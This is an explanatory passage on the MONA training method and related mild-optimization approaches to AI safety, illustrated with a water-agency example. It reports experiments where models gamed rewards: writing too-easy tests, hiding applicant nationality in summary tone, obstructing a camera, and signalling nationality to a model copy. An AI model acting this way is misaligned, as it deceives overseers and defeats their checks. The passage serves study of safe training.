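Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages actions that lead to high rewards later, even when nobody understands why they work. An AI can therefore learn to use early steps to make later ones look good. Suppose the water agency's AI first chooses where to put groundwater sensors, then decides how much to pump. If its total reward depends on the sensor readings, it may learn to put the sensors where the water is highest.

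Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, suggest rewarding each step separately. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The AI's reward for a step is

$$r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

where the second part is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be in future. The overseer makes this judgement without waiting for the results. A hydrologist would approve of sensors that cover the whole basin, and the AI would gain nothing from flattering readings later. This resembles an oracle's episodic reward, but the overseer looks ahead on the AI's behalf.

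Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its programs passed those tests but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training had something to improve.

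In the second setting, a loan office, a model summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers made nationality perfectly predict the "correct" decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than an identical Welsh applicant's. With MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decisions, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

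The third was a simple grid game in which a camera ended the round when a block fell into a hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera and push in a second block for extra reward. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one block, as intended.

MONA lost this benefit when approval depended on results. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of a model finished each application, and approval depended on how well the copy's decision turned out. The AI learned to use its summary to pass the applicant's nationality to that copy. A water agency could easily make a similar mistake by running each proposed step through its simulator and approving whatever scored well.

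The method also does not prevent harm within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognised the test cases and printed the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than overseers can judge accurately. "Build a desalination plant" would be far too large a step, so the agency would have to approve the intake and the brine pipe separately.

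Approval also limits what the AI can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because an overseer would not have seen its value. They thought people could still find and fix most problems in the systems of early 2025, and they do not recommend the method for those systems.

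### Is the lost performance worth it?

Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, do not expect satisficers or quantilizers to provide enough safety to justify their drawbacks. They argue that optimising less hard restricts everything an AI plans and does, which significantly reduces its performance. They are more hopeful about short horizons with approval, which was the main method of this kind that anyone had tested on advanced systems.

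They support their judgement with argument and don't measure how much is lost. It is convincing for something like a coding assistant, which makes hundreds of small choices a day that people can check and undo. An option list would restrict such an assistant even more than a quantilizer would. The judgement is less convincing for a water agency that makes one choice in thirty years, because a slightly cheaper plan is worth little compared with the harm of a ruined basin.

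Shah and colleagues are also more positive about limiting an AI's autonomy. They think giving AI systems well-defined tasks and limited resources would not lose too much value, because work such as finding cures needs expertise but rarely full autonomy. An AI that predicts the effects of six strategies without carrying any of them out fits this description well.

Some AI safety researchers argue that people could get many of the benefits of superintelligence from systems that are powerful in one field but too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. One of their examples is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They also want people to be able to interrupt such a system before it does serious damage. If these systems proved valuable enough, companies might have less reason to race towards unrestricted ones.

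This case relied partly on language models having uneven abilities in early 2025. Models have become much more capable since then, so developers would probably have to limit their abilities deliberately. An AI that knew hydrology but little about software or persuasion would find it harder to bypass the agency's list. It could still exploit a fault in the score if it were free to write its own plans, so the agency would have a reason to use the list as well as limit the AI's abilities.

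| Method | What people supply | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option list | A few acceptable plans and a score | Harm at most $k$ times the average for a list of $k$ plans | Plans leave decisions open or combine badly, or none of them is good |
| Quantilizer | A trusted distribution of plans and a score | Expected harm at most $1/q$ times that of the distribution | The distribution is unsafe, choices repeat, or missed benefits hide harms |
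| Target-seeking agent | An acceptable range for each measure and a correct model of the world | Expected totals within the range | The measures or the model are faulty, or the average hides extremes |
| Meeting halfway | A person who does the task in a way the AI can copy, and an evaluator | If training succeeds, behaviour that the evaluator cannot tell from a person's | The evaluator misses differences, or the person and the AI share no way to do the task |
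| Score with a KL limit | Examples of human behaviour, a score and a limit | Behaviour close to a model of people | The model is unsure in new situations, and the AI exploits this |
| Cautious imitator with a KL limit | The same, plus people who can help | With high probability, behaviour at least as close to real people as the limit requires | Nobody can build it yet, and it may often need help |
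| Short horizon with approval | An overseer who can judge each step | No reward for using one step to exploit a later one | A single step does harm, or approval depends on results |
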